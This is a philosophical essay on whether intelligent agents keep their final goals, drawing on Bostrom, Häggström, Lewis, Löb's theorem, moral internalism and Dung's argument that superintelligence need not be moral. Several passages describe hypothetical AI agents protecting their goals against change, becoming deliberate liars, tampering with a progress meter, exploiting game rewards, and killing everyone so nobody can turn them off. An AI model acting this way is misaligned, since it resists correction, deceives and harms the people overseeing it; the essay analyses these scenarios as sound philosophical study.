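A machine that wants only paperclips can work out that it will make more of them if it keeps wanting them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that nearly any intelligent system will protect its goals for this reason, and Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity. It applies only to final goals, because an agent routinely drops instrumental goals when it learns something new. Kind agents have the same reason to protect their goals. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse, because he doesn't want people killed and can foresee what he would do after taking it.

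### Two machines and two policies

To compare two goals, an agent needs a standard. Häggström points out that a paperclip machine wondering whether to protect ecosystems instead has not yet changed its goal, so the standard it has is still the number of paperclips. Suppose one machine wants only paperclips and another wants only to preserve forest. They are equally capable, and each runs a region of its own. Each can keep its present goal or switch to the other machine's goal, with these results:

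| Machine | Policy | Paperclips | Hectares of forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip machine | Keep | 900 million | 10 |
| Paperclip machine | Switch | 50 million | 800 |
| Forest machine | Keep | 50 million | 800 |
| Forest machine | Switch | 900 million | 10 |

The paperclip machine compares 900 million paperclips with 50 million, the forest machine compares 800 hectares with 10, and both keep their goals. Neither has made a mistake, but each would switch goals if it used the other's standard.

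It is therefore easy for an agent to approve of its own goals. A machine that wanted to end malaria would approve of its goal, and so would a coherent Caligula who wanted to make people suffer. Most people would say that the first goal is much better than the second, but both pass the test because the agent judges each goal by that goal's own standard.

The argument makes some assumptions about how the agent thinks. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put it in mathematical form and looked for cases where it fails. They concluded that the ability to rewrite itself is harmless to an agent's goal if and only if the agent anticipates what the rewriting will do and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent that doesn't anticipate the effects may change its goal without noticing that this matters. The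 other condition is easier to see in symbols. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the states of the world at later times, and let V₀ be the value that the agent's present goal assigns to a state. An agent that meets the condition tries to maximise

V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

Another kind of agent values each state by whatever goal it will have at the time:

V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

If this agent can choose its later goals, it should adopt one that every outcome fully satisfies, and then do nothing. For example, a paperclip machine built this way would soon stop making paperclips.

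### Whether giving up a goal is a mistake about means

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They think it requires an agent to take the means to the goals it currently has, and that abandoning a goal never breaks this rule. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She paints all day Monday but doesn't press it. On Tuesday the wall is half blue and she no longer wants to finish it. On their view she was never irrational, because she stopped painting only after she had lost the goal.

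A critic in an online discussion of the paper replied that the agent was irrational on Monday, when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew she wouldn't get one without pressing it. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They accept that an agent is normally irrational to deprive itself of something it will need, but they make an exception when that thing is the goal itself, because the agent can't then fail at a goal it still has. The critic answered that an agent is instrumentally irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means to its goal, whether or not it is later around to fail.

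Who is right depends on what Marian wanted. Parfit observed that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if she still feels like swimming then. If Marian wanted to paint only for as long as she felt like painting, she lost nothing by letting the desire go. If she wanted the wall to be blue regardless, the critic is right, and her decision on Monday made no more sense than throwing away her brushes. The paperclip machine's goal is for paperclips to exist, whether or not it still has that goal later, so it has the same reason to protect its goal as to protect its factory.

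In the discussion, Southan concedes that keeping a goal usually helps an agent to achieve it, and says he isn't predicting that machines will abandon their goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to examine what instrumental rationality favours in an agent with randomly selected desires, and found a bias towards keeping those desires. This bias gives Bostrom some support, though it is weaker than a rule.

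### When an agent changes its goal anyway

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent may deliberately change a final goal. First, others may be able to see its goals and treat it better if it changes them. For instance, an agent that nobody trusts to keep a bargain might make honouring its commitments a final goal and let its partners check. Second, other agents may care about its goals directly, which gives it a reason to change them to please or frustrate those agents. Third, it may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. Fourth, part of its utility function may take up memory that would be more valuable for something else. For example, a paperclip-making machine might have a clause about platinum paperclips that takes up memory worth 1,000 paperclips. If the clause has a one-in-a-million chance of making a difference of a million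 paperclips, its expected value is one paperclip, so the machine should delete it.

In Häggström's thought experiment, a more powerful machine gives a captured paperclip maximiser an ultimatum. If the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, the machine will give it 10^17 paperclips, a heap the size of a mountain. If it refuses, the machine will destroy it. The maximiser rewrites its goal because it sees that obeying leads to more paperclips, though it may no longer want them afterwards.

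Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe many more such cases. In most of them, the agent expects to score higher on its old utility function if it adopts a new one, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe the change.

A promise is the simplest example. Suppose Alice can give the paperclip machine help worth 100 paperclips, and it promises her a reward that would use up 30. Once she has helped, the machine will have more paperclips if it breaks the promise. Alice foresees this and doesn't help, so the machine gets nothing. If it visibly alters its utility function so that it counts breaking a promise as worse than losing 30 paperclips, she helps, and it ends up with 70 paperclips, a better result even by its original utility function.

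A change that serves the machine's current goals can make its character worse. Miller and colleagues imagine the machine defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and only raids the fields if he can't tell which it is. Suppose the machine loses 100 paperclips if the castle is destroyed and 20 if the fields are raided. A machine that cannot lie will announce that the castle is strong when it is, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, and it loses 50 on average. The attacker learns nothing from a known liar, so he only raids the fields, and the liar loses 20. In another case, a machine that expects enemies publicly gives itself a horror of green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to torment it, which serves its original goal of having more paperclips of any color.

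A series of such changes can end badly. Suppose the paperclip machine allies with a thumbtack machine, and to create trust both adopt a utility function that gives half weight to each product. They then meet a stronger machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. If they fight, they expect to make 40 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks, which is worth ½ × 40 + ½ × 40 = 40 by their shared standard. If they give in, they expect no paperclips and 200 thumbtacks, which is worth 100, so they give in. The paperclip machine approved of both changes when it made them, and it now wants as few paperclips as possible.

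Miller and colleagues suggest that the agent should have protected itself at the first change by also acquiring a strong aversion to any later change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goal. But allies have less reason to trust an agent with such an aversion, and the agent made the first change to gain their trust.

Miller and colleagues present these cases as counterexamples to a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which says that nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence in any environment. They accept that these cases don't refute the weaker version, which requires only that the two go together in some environment. Bostrom's claim about what is possible "in principle" seems to need only the weaker version.

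In nearly all these cases the agent changes its goal because the change will bring about more of what it already wants, not because it finds the new goal worthier. The clearest exception is an agent with a final goal about its own goals. Bostrom's human example is a person who doesn't much care for children now but decides to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake. She may already value becoming someone who loves in that way, but even then she is relying on a value she has.

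### Lindenfors's question

When Patrik Lindenfors asked why the machine couldn't simply switch to a better goal, Häggström replied that a machine which did so would have had a different final goal all along. We could read this reply as defining an agent's final goal as whatever accounts for everything it ever does, including any change of heart. Final goals are then perfectly stable, but only because we describe every change as a result of an earlier goal. We could likewise say that a soldier who becomes a monk had always wanted to fight until he found something better. Broome's example of Maurice shows that no choices can violate transitivity if an agent may redescribe its options freely. Similarly, if we may redescribe an agent's goals freely, the claim that intelligent agents keep their goals no longer predicts anything, because no change of mind could count against it.

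Miller and colleagues make a similar argument about a machine that has an internal meter recording progress towards its goal and learns to push the reading up directly. They say we should conclude that its goal was a high reading all along. This redescription is more useful because it leads to a prediction we could test. A machine whose goal was a high reading would tamper with the meter whenever it safely could, while one whose goal was making paperclips would protect the meter to keep its count accurate.

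The reply to Lindenfors could be useful in the same way if "final goal" refers to something in the machine now, such as a utility function that controls its choices. But then it remains open whether an argument could change the machine's goals without appealing to that function. Häggström admits this circularity in his reply, since the stability of final goals is part of the theory he is defending. That theory would fail if there were an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

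His admission doesn't change the table of two machines, because a machine that judges goals only by its present goal will still usually keep that goal. But it removes any assurance that every intelligent machine judges goals this way. Armstrong suggested to Häggström that we picture a machine's goal as a point that moves as the machine reflects. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but in only one place if the Tall Order is true. There may also be a moderate number of resting places, so that a machine's final goal would depend partly on where it started. Nobody knows which picture is right, and the machine's approval of its present goal doesn't help us find out, since it would approve of its goal at any resting place.

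### Methods that recommend themselves

Agents can also approve or disapprove of their ways of forming beliefs. Lewis, in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), discusses people choosing an inductive method, a systematic way of letting evidence determine how strongly to believe things. They want the most accurate method, but they need a method to estimate how accurate each one is. Lewis compares this to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines. A reader would need to know which magazine to trust before she could use its ranking to choose one.

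Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival. He doesn't think this is enough to make it trustworthy, and borrows the example of a fortune-teller who looked into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing was reliable, and saw the answer "Yes". But he thinks a trustworthy method must be immodest, because anyone who fully trusted a method that rated a rival as more accurate would have to trust that estimate and switch to the rival.

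To see how much the requirement rules out, Lewis applies it to a family of methods that Rudolf Carnap had described. Suppose an urn holds red and blue balls, and someone has drawn a sample of s balls, of which r are red. Each method pretends that she has also drawn λ imaginary balls, half of them red, so its probability that the next ball is red is

(r + λ/2) / (s + λ).

The larger λ is, the more cautiously the method learns. If she has drawn a single red ball, the method with λ = 2 gives a probability of (1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 2/3 that the next ball will be red. With λ = 0, the probability is 1.

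Lewis proved that on a standard measure of accuracy, exactly one of Carnap's methods is immodest on any given sample. Unfortunately, when every ball in the sample is the same colour, that method is λ = 0. After one red ball it gives probability 1 to all the others being red, so its expected error is zero. Each cautious method rates some other method as more accurate. If the urn holds 16 balls, Lewis's formula implies that after one red ball the method with λ = 2 rates λ = 5/3 as more accurate. The method with λ = 5/3 in turn favours about 1.4, and anyone who kept switching in this way would get closer and closer to λ = 0.

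Lewis regards it as plainly unreasonable to be certain about a whole urn after seeing one ball. He already has this view of what a sensible person would believe, and he uses it to reject the only method in the family that is best by its own estimates, so he doesn't treat self-approval as sufficient. He still requires immodesty, and concludes that something else must be given up, probably the measure of accuracy.

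Lewis also remarks that if every method turned out to be immodest, requiring immodesty wouldn't help us choose one. The same problem arises with final goals. In ordinary circumstances, nearly any final goal passes when an agent judges it by that same goal, so the test can't be used to choose among them.

### A theory of choice that recommends replacing itself

Some ways of deciding are not the best ones to use, even by their own standards. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act that will cause the best results. The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. A woman faces a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box. She may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if he predicted she would take only that box, and left it empty if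 he predicted she would take both.

Causal decision theory tells her to take both. The money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and in either case taking both boxes gets her an extra $1,000. But suppose someone offers her a pill the day before the predictor studies her. The pill will turn her into a person who takes only the closed box. If she swallows it, she can expect

0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000,

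and if she doesn't, she can expect

0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

The pill will cause the predictor to expect something different of her, so causal decision theory implies that she should take it and thereby stop following the theory.

Lewis's argument about inductive methods does not make this a reason to reject causal decision theory, because his argument concerned accuracy. When a method estimates that a rival is more accurate, it implies that the rival's answers are better than its own. Causal decision theory implies only that the predictor will reward people who are going to take one box, not that taking one box is the better choice once he has acted. Similarly, if *Consumer Bulletin* advised its readers to subscribe to a rival because shops gave the rival's subscribers a discount, readers could follow that advice and still think *Consumer Bulletin* had the better reviews. Lewis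 himself thought people should take both boxes, and he held that in this problem the riches go to irrational people.

Parfit gave a more violent example of the same kind, in which a robber threatens to hurt a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while, so the robber can no longer influence him with threats. It was rational to take the drug, but the things he does under its influence are still irrational. A rich eccentric could create a similar situation for almost any theory by giving $1,000,000 to everyone who would from now on choose whatever came first in the alphabet. Any theory that valued money would recommend becoming such a person, but it would be strange to conclude that all those theories were false.

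The critics of causal decision theory have a better point about timing. If the predictor studied the woman last week, a pill today can't affect his prediction, so the theory tells her to refuse it. If she could write her own rule for the future, she would choose to take one box when the prediction comes after today and both boxes when it came before. To critics, that rule looks as arbitrary as the hedonist's exception for Tuesdays. Unlike the hedonist, a causal decision theorist can answer that the date matters because the woman can affect only predictions that nobody has made yet.

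Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI safety, and Nate Soares defend a rival called functional decision theory, in which an agent considers what would follow if its whole procedure for deciding gave one answer or another. Such an agent takes only the closed box and doesn't need a pill. It is also meant to resist some kinds of blackmail, and Häggström thinks his kidnapped paperclip machine would probably refuse the ultimatum if it followed this theory. These may be good reasons to prefer the theory. But that it recommends its own use in cases where its rival doesn't is a weak reason, unless we already agree that a theory of choice should be judged by how other people treat those who follow it.

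### What a formal system cannot prove about itself

An agent might look for a proof that its reasoning is reliable, not just an estimate, but mathematical logic limits what it can prove about its own reasoning.

Let T be a consistent formal system, with axioms that a computer could list, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Because proofs can be coded as numbers, T has sentences about what T itself can prove. T is sound if everything it proves is true. To establish its own soundness, it would have to prove, for every sentence A,

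if T proves A, then A.

Suppose A is "0 = 1". T can already prove that 0 is not 1, so if it could also prove this conditional, it could prove that it never proves 0 = 1. That would be a proof of its own consistency, which Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 is impossible for any consistent system of this kind.

Martin Löb extended the result in 1955 by showing that T can prove "if T proves A, then A" only when it can prove A itself. Suppose T proves the conditional, and add "A is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that T doesn't prove A, which means that adding "A is false" to T creates no contradiction. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "A is false" to T produces a contradiction, T proves A.

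Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to machines in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They consider an agent that acts only when it can prove, in T, that the act serves its goal. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check each of the successor's future acts, because it doesn't know what situations will arise. It would like to argue that the successor will act only on what T proves, that whatever T proves is true, and that the successor's acts will therefore serve the goal. Löb's theorem prevents it from proving the middle step. The agent could still approve a successor that used a weaker system, if T could prove that system sound. But that successor would in turn need a weaker one, so each generation could prove less than the last.

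This means that an agent can want to pass on its goal and still be unable to prove that its successor will serve it. The obstacle applies to agents that insist on proof, so it matters little to an engineer who tests a machine and judges that it will probably work. An agent that lacks a proof of its own soundness is also not unusual, since every consistent system of this kind lacks one. An inconsistent system can prove that it is sound, because it can prove every sentence. We would therefore have to conclude that a reasoner of this kind was unreliable if it proved its own reliability.

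### Where justification stops

A stronger system can prove that T is sound, but then we can ask why we should trust the stronger system. This is one case of an ancient problem about justification. If someone keeps asking for reasons, the answers must go on forever, go in a circle, or stop at a claim we can't argue for further. None of these looks satisfactory. Hume's problem about bread has the same form, because the obvious defence of learning from experience is that it has worked so far, and that defence itself relies on experience.

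Yudkowsky defends a kind of circular reasoning in his 2008 essay "Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom". He asks why he should trust induction, or the preference for simpler explanations, and answers that he can only examine these habits with his own mind, which already uses them. He thinks he should still examine them as critically as he can. He takes nothing on faith, because everything is open to question, and he may well find habits he should change.

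He sees the difficulty and describes creatures who reason the opposite way. They think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When someone asks why they keep using a rule that always fails, they answer that it has never worked before, which by their rule is a good reason to expect it to work next time.

Yudkowsky's loop differs from the creatures' because it could have failed by its own standard. If learning from experience had kept failing, those failures would have counted against it, whereas the creatures' rule treats failure as support. This is a real advantage, but only someone who already thinks that a record of success matters will see it as one. Yudkowsky also considers the worry that most minds that reached agreement with themselves would be wrong, and replies that natural selection made ours, so they aren't a random sample. This is probably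 true, but our evidence for natural selection comes from learning from experience, so the creatures could reject it. His essay is good advice for people who already reason more or less as he does, but it doesn't solve the regress problem if that requires an argument that would persuade any possible mind.

If nobody can give a non-circular justification of their goals, an agent that can't is in the same position as everybody else. We use "irrational" to criticise some ways of thinking in comparison with others, which we can't do with a standard that every possible agent fails. A sceptic could still accept that everyone is irrational. Lewis replied to a similar scepticism about induction that an argument which leaves us with no reasonable method must have gone wrong somewhere, and that seems right here too.

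Many philosophers think that justification can properly stop somewhere, for instance at the badness of agony. On this view, lacking a further argument for a goal is not in itself a fault. A critic can still say that the paperclip machine's justification stops in the wrong place, but that is a claim about the value of paperclips and needs its own support.

The difference between the two loops doesn't seem to provide that support. Experience could have counted against induction, but nothing that happens to the machine could count against paperclips. If it learns that keeping its goal will produce fewer of them, as in Häggström's ultimatum, it will change its goal for the sake of paperclips, but no result would show it that they weren't worth making. The same is true of someone who wants to avoid agony. She might agree to a painful operation if she discovers that it will spare her worse pain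 later, but it is hard to think of anything she could discover that would show her that agony didn't matter.

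## An agent that can state moral reasons and is not moved by them

A machine that judges everything by the number of paperclips could still learn moral philosophy well, if only to predict what people will do. Philosophers were discussing a human version of this agent, the amoralist, long before anyone worried about machines. The amoralist understands morality and argues well about it but is not moved by it.

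Suppose Helen sits on a hospital's ethics committee, where the doctors value her advice. She has promised to drive a neighbour to his chemotherapy on Thursday. That day she would rather read, so she stays at home. She can explain better than he could why this is wrong: he relied on her, he is frightened, and he can't find anyone else at such short notice. The explanation has no effect on what she wants, even though she isn't depressed or struggling with temptation.

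Unlike Talia, who had no argument for counting grass, Helen has several good arguments against staying at home, but they don't move her. Whether she is irrational depends on whether she really judges, as she seems to, that she ought not to stay at home.

### Whether a moral judgement has to motivate

People's motives usually follow their moral judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of Jones, who thinks abortion is wrong and joins protests outside a clinic. If Thomson persuades her that abortion is permissible, we expect Jones to stop going. Motivational internalists explain this by saying that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without having some motivation to do it. Externalists think motivation also depends on something else, such as a desire to do the right thing, which most people happen to have.

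Helen looks like a counterexample to internalism. Internalists usually reply that she can't exist as described. They suggest that she may be insincere, or that she may use "wrong" in what R. M. Hare called an inverted-commas sense, to mean what other people call wrong. A criminal who hopes for a shorter sentence may use the word this way when he tells the judge he knows he did wrong. But Helen isn't trying to please anybody, and she often disagrees with other people about what is wrong. An internalist can still say that she doesn't fully grasp the concept, but if the only evidence for this is her lack of motivation, the reply is circular.

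Michael Smith argued that externalists can't explain people like Jones without making them unattractive. If her motives change only because she wants to do whatever is right, then she cares about the women at the clinic only because caring about them is right. Smith called this kind of motive "a fetish or moral vice", since good people care about others directly. Externalists answered that a person can both want to do what is right and care about others directly. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir suggested that someone may first help out of a desire to be moral and then come to want to help for its own sake. For example, people who start visiting an elderly relative out of duty sometimes end up looking forward to it. So externalists can explain Jones as well as internalists can, and her case doesn't show that Helen is impossible.

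### The condition of practical rationality

Depression causes more trouble for strict internalism. A severely depressed man may know that he ought to answer his daughter's letter and feel no motivation to do it. Milevski (2016), in *Weakness of will and motivational internalism*, describes the general objection that practical irrationality can destroy a person's moral motivation while leaving her understanding intact.

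Many internalists therefore accept only a conditional version, which says that

if a person sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something, and she meets condition C, then she has some motivation to do it.

C might be psychological normality or practical rationality. If it is practical rationality, Helen can make a sincere moral judgement and be unmoved by it only if she is irrational. Her case would resemble Scanlon's central kind of irrationality, in which a person's attitudes conflict with her own judgement.

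The resemblance depends on whether Helen judges only that it would be wrong to stay at home, or also that she has most reason not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone could judge that keeping a promise would be right without judging that she has a reason to keep it. She might not have thought about the connection, or might believe, perhaps mistakenly, that there isn't one. If Helen accepts both judgements and is still unmoved, she is irrational by Scanlon's test. If she accepts only the first, nothing she wants conflicts with what she thinks she has reason to do. A conditional internalist who still calls her irrational needs to show that moral requirements give her reasons whether or not she cares about them.

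### Williams and the husband who doesn't care

Bernard Williams denied that moral requirements give everyone a reason to act. His view is internalism about reasons, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes from internalism about judgements. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from motives he already has. He counted loyalties, projects and habits of feeling among these motives, and he allowed deliberation to correct false beliefs and to involve imagination. *Internal and external reasons* (Harrison and Craig, 1998) explains that, on this view, the requirements of justice give a person a reason only if he wants to be just. The same is true of prudence, so Parfit's man who half ignores everything more than a year away may have no reason to change.

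Williams's best-known example is a man who treats his wife badly. Someone tells him that he has a reason to be nicer to her, because she is his wife, and he says he doesn't care. If he wished not to hurt her but thought she enjoyed his jokes about her, learning that they made her cry might move him. But he has no such wish, or any other motive that would lead him to treat her better. Williams thought we could call him cruel, inconsiderate and selfish. But people who insist that he also has a reason he is ignoring seem to be accusing him of irrationality, and Williams could find nothing irrational in what he had done.

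The example rests on an argument about explanation. If something is a reason for the husband, it must be possible for him to act because of it. If the reason didn't depend on any of his motives, he would have to reason his way to a new motive without starting from any he already had. Williams didn't see how this was possible. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, claims that everyone has misunderstood Williams's argument, which on the standard interpretations is "perplexingly weak". An obvious weakness of the version above is that it seems to assume that recognising a reason can't itself produce a motive, while many of Williams's opponents think it can.

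Blame raises a further difficulty, which Williams considers in a passage quoted by the legal philosopher John Gardner. We may think we can blame a man for neglecting his wife even if he has no motivation to care about her. If blaming him implies that he had a reason to behave differently, this reason must be independent of his motives. Williams answered that blame often works through a motive close to the missing one, such as wanting the respect of people we respect. A man who wants his sister's good opinion may start treating his wife better when his sister blames him. But this doesn't help with the husband we most want to blame, who doesn't want anybody's respect.

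### Korsgaard's reply

Korsgaard answered Williams before he wrote about the husband, but her argument applies to that case too. In "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986), she accepts that a reason must be able to move a rational person, but denies that this supports Williams. Rage, grief and illness can stop people from responding even to ordinary reasons about means and ends. For example, a man may want to get well, know that he needs an injection, and be too frightened to have it. We don't conclude that he has no reason to have it. So when an argument fails to move the husband, he may have no reason to be kind, or he may have one and be irrational.

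To decide between these, we need to know which principles a rational person follows. If Kant's moral principle is among them, any rational person can be moved by it, whatever else he wants. The husband's indifference doesn't by itself rule out such a principle, since he may be failing to respond to it.

This is a good reply to Williams, but it doesn't show that the husband is irrational. To show that, Korsgaard needs a separate argument that practical reason includes a moral principle, and Street denies that any such principle follows from valuing as such. Smith would need his convergence claim that all fully rational agents would want the husband to be kinder. Any doubts about that claim in Caligula's case apply to the husband too.

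Scanlon's usage offers a third position. A critic who says that the husband has a reason to be kinder may mean only that his wife's unhappiness counts in favour of it, whether or not he cares. The critic can then agree with Williams that the husband isn't irrational, and call him insensitive instead. They still disagree about whether he has a reason to be kinder, but Williams can no longer object that the critic must find the husband irrational.

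### Three conditions for a superintelligence

Häggström considers what would happen if the Go-playing machine learned that killing all humans would lead to more violations of the Ten Commandments. It could easily accept this and go ahead, because it cares about Go and not about the commandments. For moral truth to change its plans, he thinks three things would have to hold:

1. Realism: there are objective moral truths.
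2. Knowability: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
3. Internalism: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them acts in accordance with them.

Together these conditions make up his Moral Realism Tall Order. He calls the second one "moral cognitivism", although philosophers normally use that term for the view that moral judgements can be true or false.

Two of these conditions seem fairly popular. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (*Analysis*, 2024), Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41 per cent towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both (0.65 × 0.41 ≈ 0.27). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

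Häggström's third condition is also stronger than the internalism most philosophers discuss. They usually claim only that a moral judgement brings some motivation, which other desires can outweigh. J. L. Mackie attributed the stronger idea to Plato, whose philosopher-kings could be trusted with unlimited power because their knowledge of the Good would overrule every contrary inclination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers uniformly reject that stronger idea. With only the weaker kind of motivation, the Go machine might give the wrongness of killing everyone the same weight as losing 50 games. It would still kill everyone if it expected to win 1,000 more games with nobody left to turn it off.

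Even if all three conditions held, people might not be safe. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of a machine that obeys hedonistic utilitarianism, supposing that to be the true morality. The machine would have strong reasons to rearrange all matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is probably not human brains. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the machine could use almost all of the accessible universe as long as it left the Milky Way to people.

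The online essay *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* defends a less demanding argument. Intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, including moral ones, and moral beliefs constrain final goals, so a superintelligence would probably be moral. The essay allows that a strong externalist could reject the step from beliefs to goals. One commenter replies that believing there is an objectively privileged system in which an act is wrong is far from believing that the act is wrong, and that even the second belief is far from deciding not to do it. Another points out that each step describes a tendency, which may be weak. If three independent steps each held 70 per cent of the time, all three would hold only about 34 per cent of the time.

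### Dung on what counts as a moral judgement

For the sake of argument, Dung grants the strong form of internalism, which has no condition about rationality. He argues that even this form gives no assurance about how a machine will behave. Internalism is a claim about when we may say that someone is making a moral judgement, so we can't use it to predict what a system will do after it produces the sentence "Killing is wrong".

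Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then, without hesitating, turns everybody into paperclips. Internalism allows that this could happen, but implies that the machine was not sincerely judging that killing is wrong. Similarly, the conceptual truth that no bachelor is married doesn't stop a bachelor from marrying, but only means that we have to stop calling him a bachelor when he does.

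A defender of the Tall Order could answer that Dung has left out the knowability condition. If any superintelligence would know the moral truths, and knowing them involves judging sincerely, then internalism does imply that it would be motivated. This inference is valid, but if knowing that killing is wrong requires caring about it, we can't assume that a machine will know that it is wrong just because the machine is intelligent. Dung argues that the paperclip machine lacks the motivation, and that this lack has nothing to do with its intelligence. If knowing doesn't require caring, the machine may know that killing is wrong and do it anyway. Either way, the defender needs a reason to think that intelligence brings caring with it, and internalism doesn't provide one.

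Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and Scanlon all hold that a moral belief can motivate without help from an earlier desire. One argument for this is that if we ask a man why he resisted a strong temptation, he will probably say he believed it was wrong to give in, without mentioning any desire. Followers of Hume reply that people are often mistaken about their own motives, and that he may have had a desire he didn't notice. Even if he is right about himself, he is a human who grew up among people who praised him for doing the right thing, so his experience is weak evidence about a machine with a different history.

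### Learning ethics along with everything else

Looking at how agents become intelligent is a more promising way to connect intelligence with caring. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that people use the same general capacities to learn to respond to evidence and to ethically relevant features. If so, it may be difficult to remove a highly intelligent system's responsiveness to ethical features without damaging its responsiveness to evidence. Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

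Much of his evidence comes from small children. An infant has to rely on her eyes and ears before she has any evidence that they are reliable, because all her evidence comes through them. She has to trust the people around her for a similar reason. To predict what they will do, she must learn to represent what they want and believe, even when it differs from what she wants and believes. She also needs those representations to notice that someone is being hurt or treated unfairly.

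Children also act on what they notice. In their second year, they will try to help a stranger finish a task that has gone wrong, without encouragement or reward. At three or four, children in a range of cultures resist an adult authority's rule if they see it as unduly harmful or unfair, and they give that as their reason.

Railton finds the same mixture of social and ethical understanding in adults. He has polled his students for years on dilemmas in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers. In one version, they could save the five by beckoning to a large man, who would step onto the track and stop the trolley with his body. Between 60 and 70 per cent say they should not beckon. In another version, they could wave the five workers off the track, but a sixth man would see the signal, step in the same direction and die. Between 70 and 90 per cent say they should wave. Most students would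 trust a roommate less if he had beckoned, but not if he had waved. Railton thinks they judge the act partly by imagining what kind of person would do it. He describes these polls as only suggestive.

He also cites research that found serious deficits in psychopaths' attention, impulse control, and ability to foresee bad outcomes, even for themselves, although popular culture often presents them as coldly brilliant. He admits that "Machiavellian" people, who exploit others, can be quite intelligent and can succeed for a long time. But he thinks a community of them would learn badly. Self-driving cars that shared their data would learn to drive safely much faster than cars that each kept it for strategic advantage.

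Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis is about final goals and allows moral reasoning to improve with intelligence. A superintelligence might write the world's best ethics papers and still want only paperclips. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks moral insight alone would change the machine's goal, but a less complete answer to Railton, who thinks cooperative motives are part of how people learn. A toddler who helps a stranger has a motive as well as an insight. Dung says that to undermine the thesis, someone would have to show that certain abilities can't develop without certain final goals. He denies that the argument from moral reasoning attempts this, but Railton comes closer to attempting it than Dung allows.

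Railton's argument applies less well to language models than to human children, who have few ways to learn without cooperating. A child learns to speak from people who talk with her, and she would learn much less if she never responded. A language model learns from a huge amount of text that people have already written, many of them cooperating with one another, and it doesn't have to cooperate with any of them. Railton's Machiavellians similarly benefit from trust that other people maintain. A paperclip machine that needed partners could keep its promises to them for as long as this produced more paperclips. Railton remarks that superintelligent machines should be able to see that humans are more valuable as partners than as "peons or fodder", but this would give such a machine a reason to treat people well only while they remained useful.

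Dung's own evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which engineers train a system by rewarding some results and not others. They can train a system to excel at collecting almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles endlessly because this earned more points than playing the game as intended. Their skill did not correct this pointless goal. But playing a video game is a narrow skill, and Dung leaves open whether an equally wide range of rewards could produce the abilities of a superintelligence. If only some rewards could, those abilities would indirectly limit the system's possible goals. He also questions how far his argument applies to systems trained in other ways.

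The history of science offers another argument for the connection, though not a strong one. In a summary of his article, Dung cites Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists became supporters of the Nazis. But many of those who left Germany were Jewish, and the regime had driven them from their posts, so they didn't need unusual moral insight to oppose it. Johannes Stark and Philipp Lenard, who had both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, supported Hitler.

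### What a language model's moral answers can show

Language models can already produce Helen's kind of argument. If a user asks one whether she may break a promise to a sick neighbour, it will probably mention his fear, his reliance on her and the short notice. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, cite growing evidence that the more capable current models also agree more closely with human moral intuitions. They think this is largely because developers deliberately trained them to. A highly capable model that never had that training, or lost its effects through further training, doesn't agree with people in the same way. So the trend doesn't show that greater ability brings better values.

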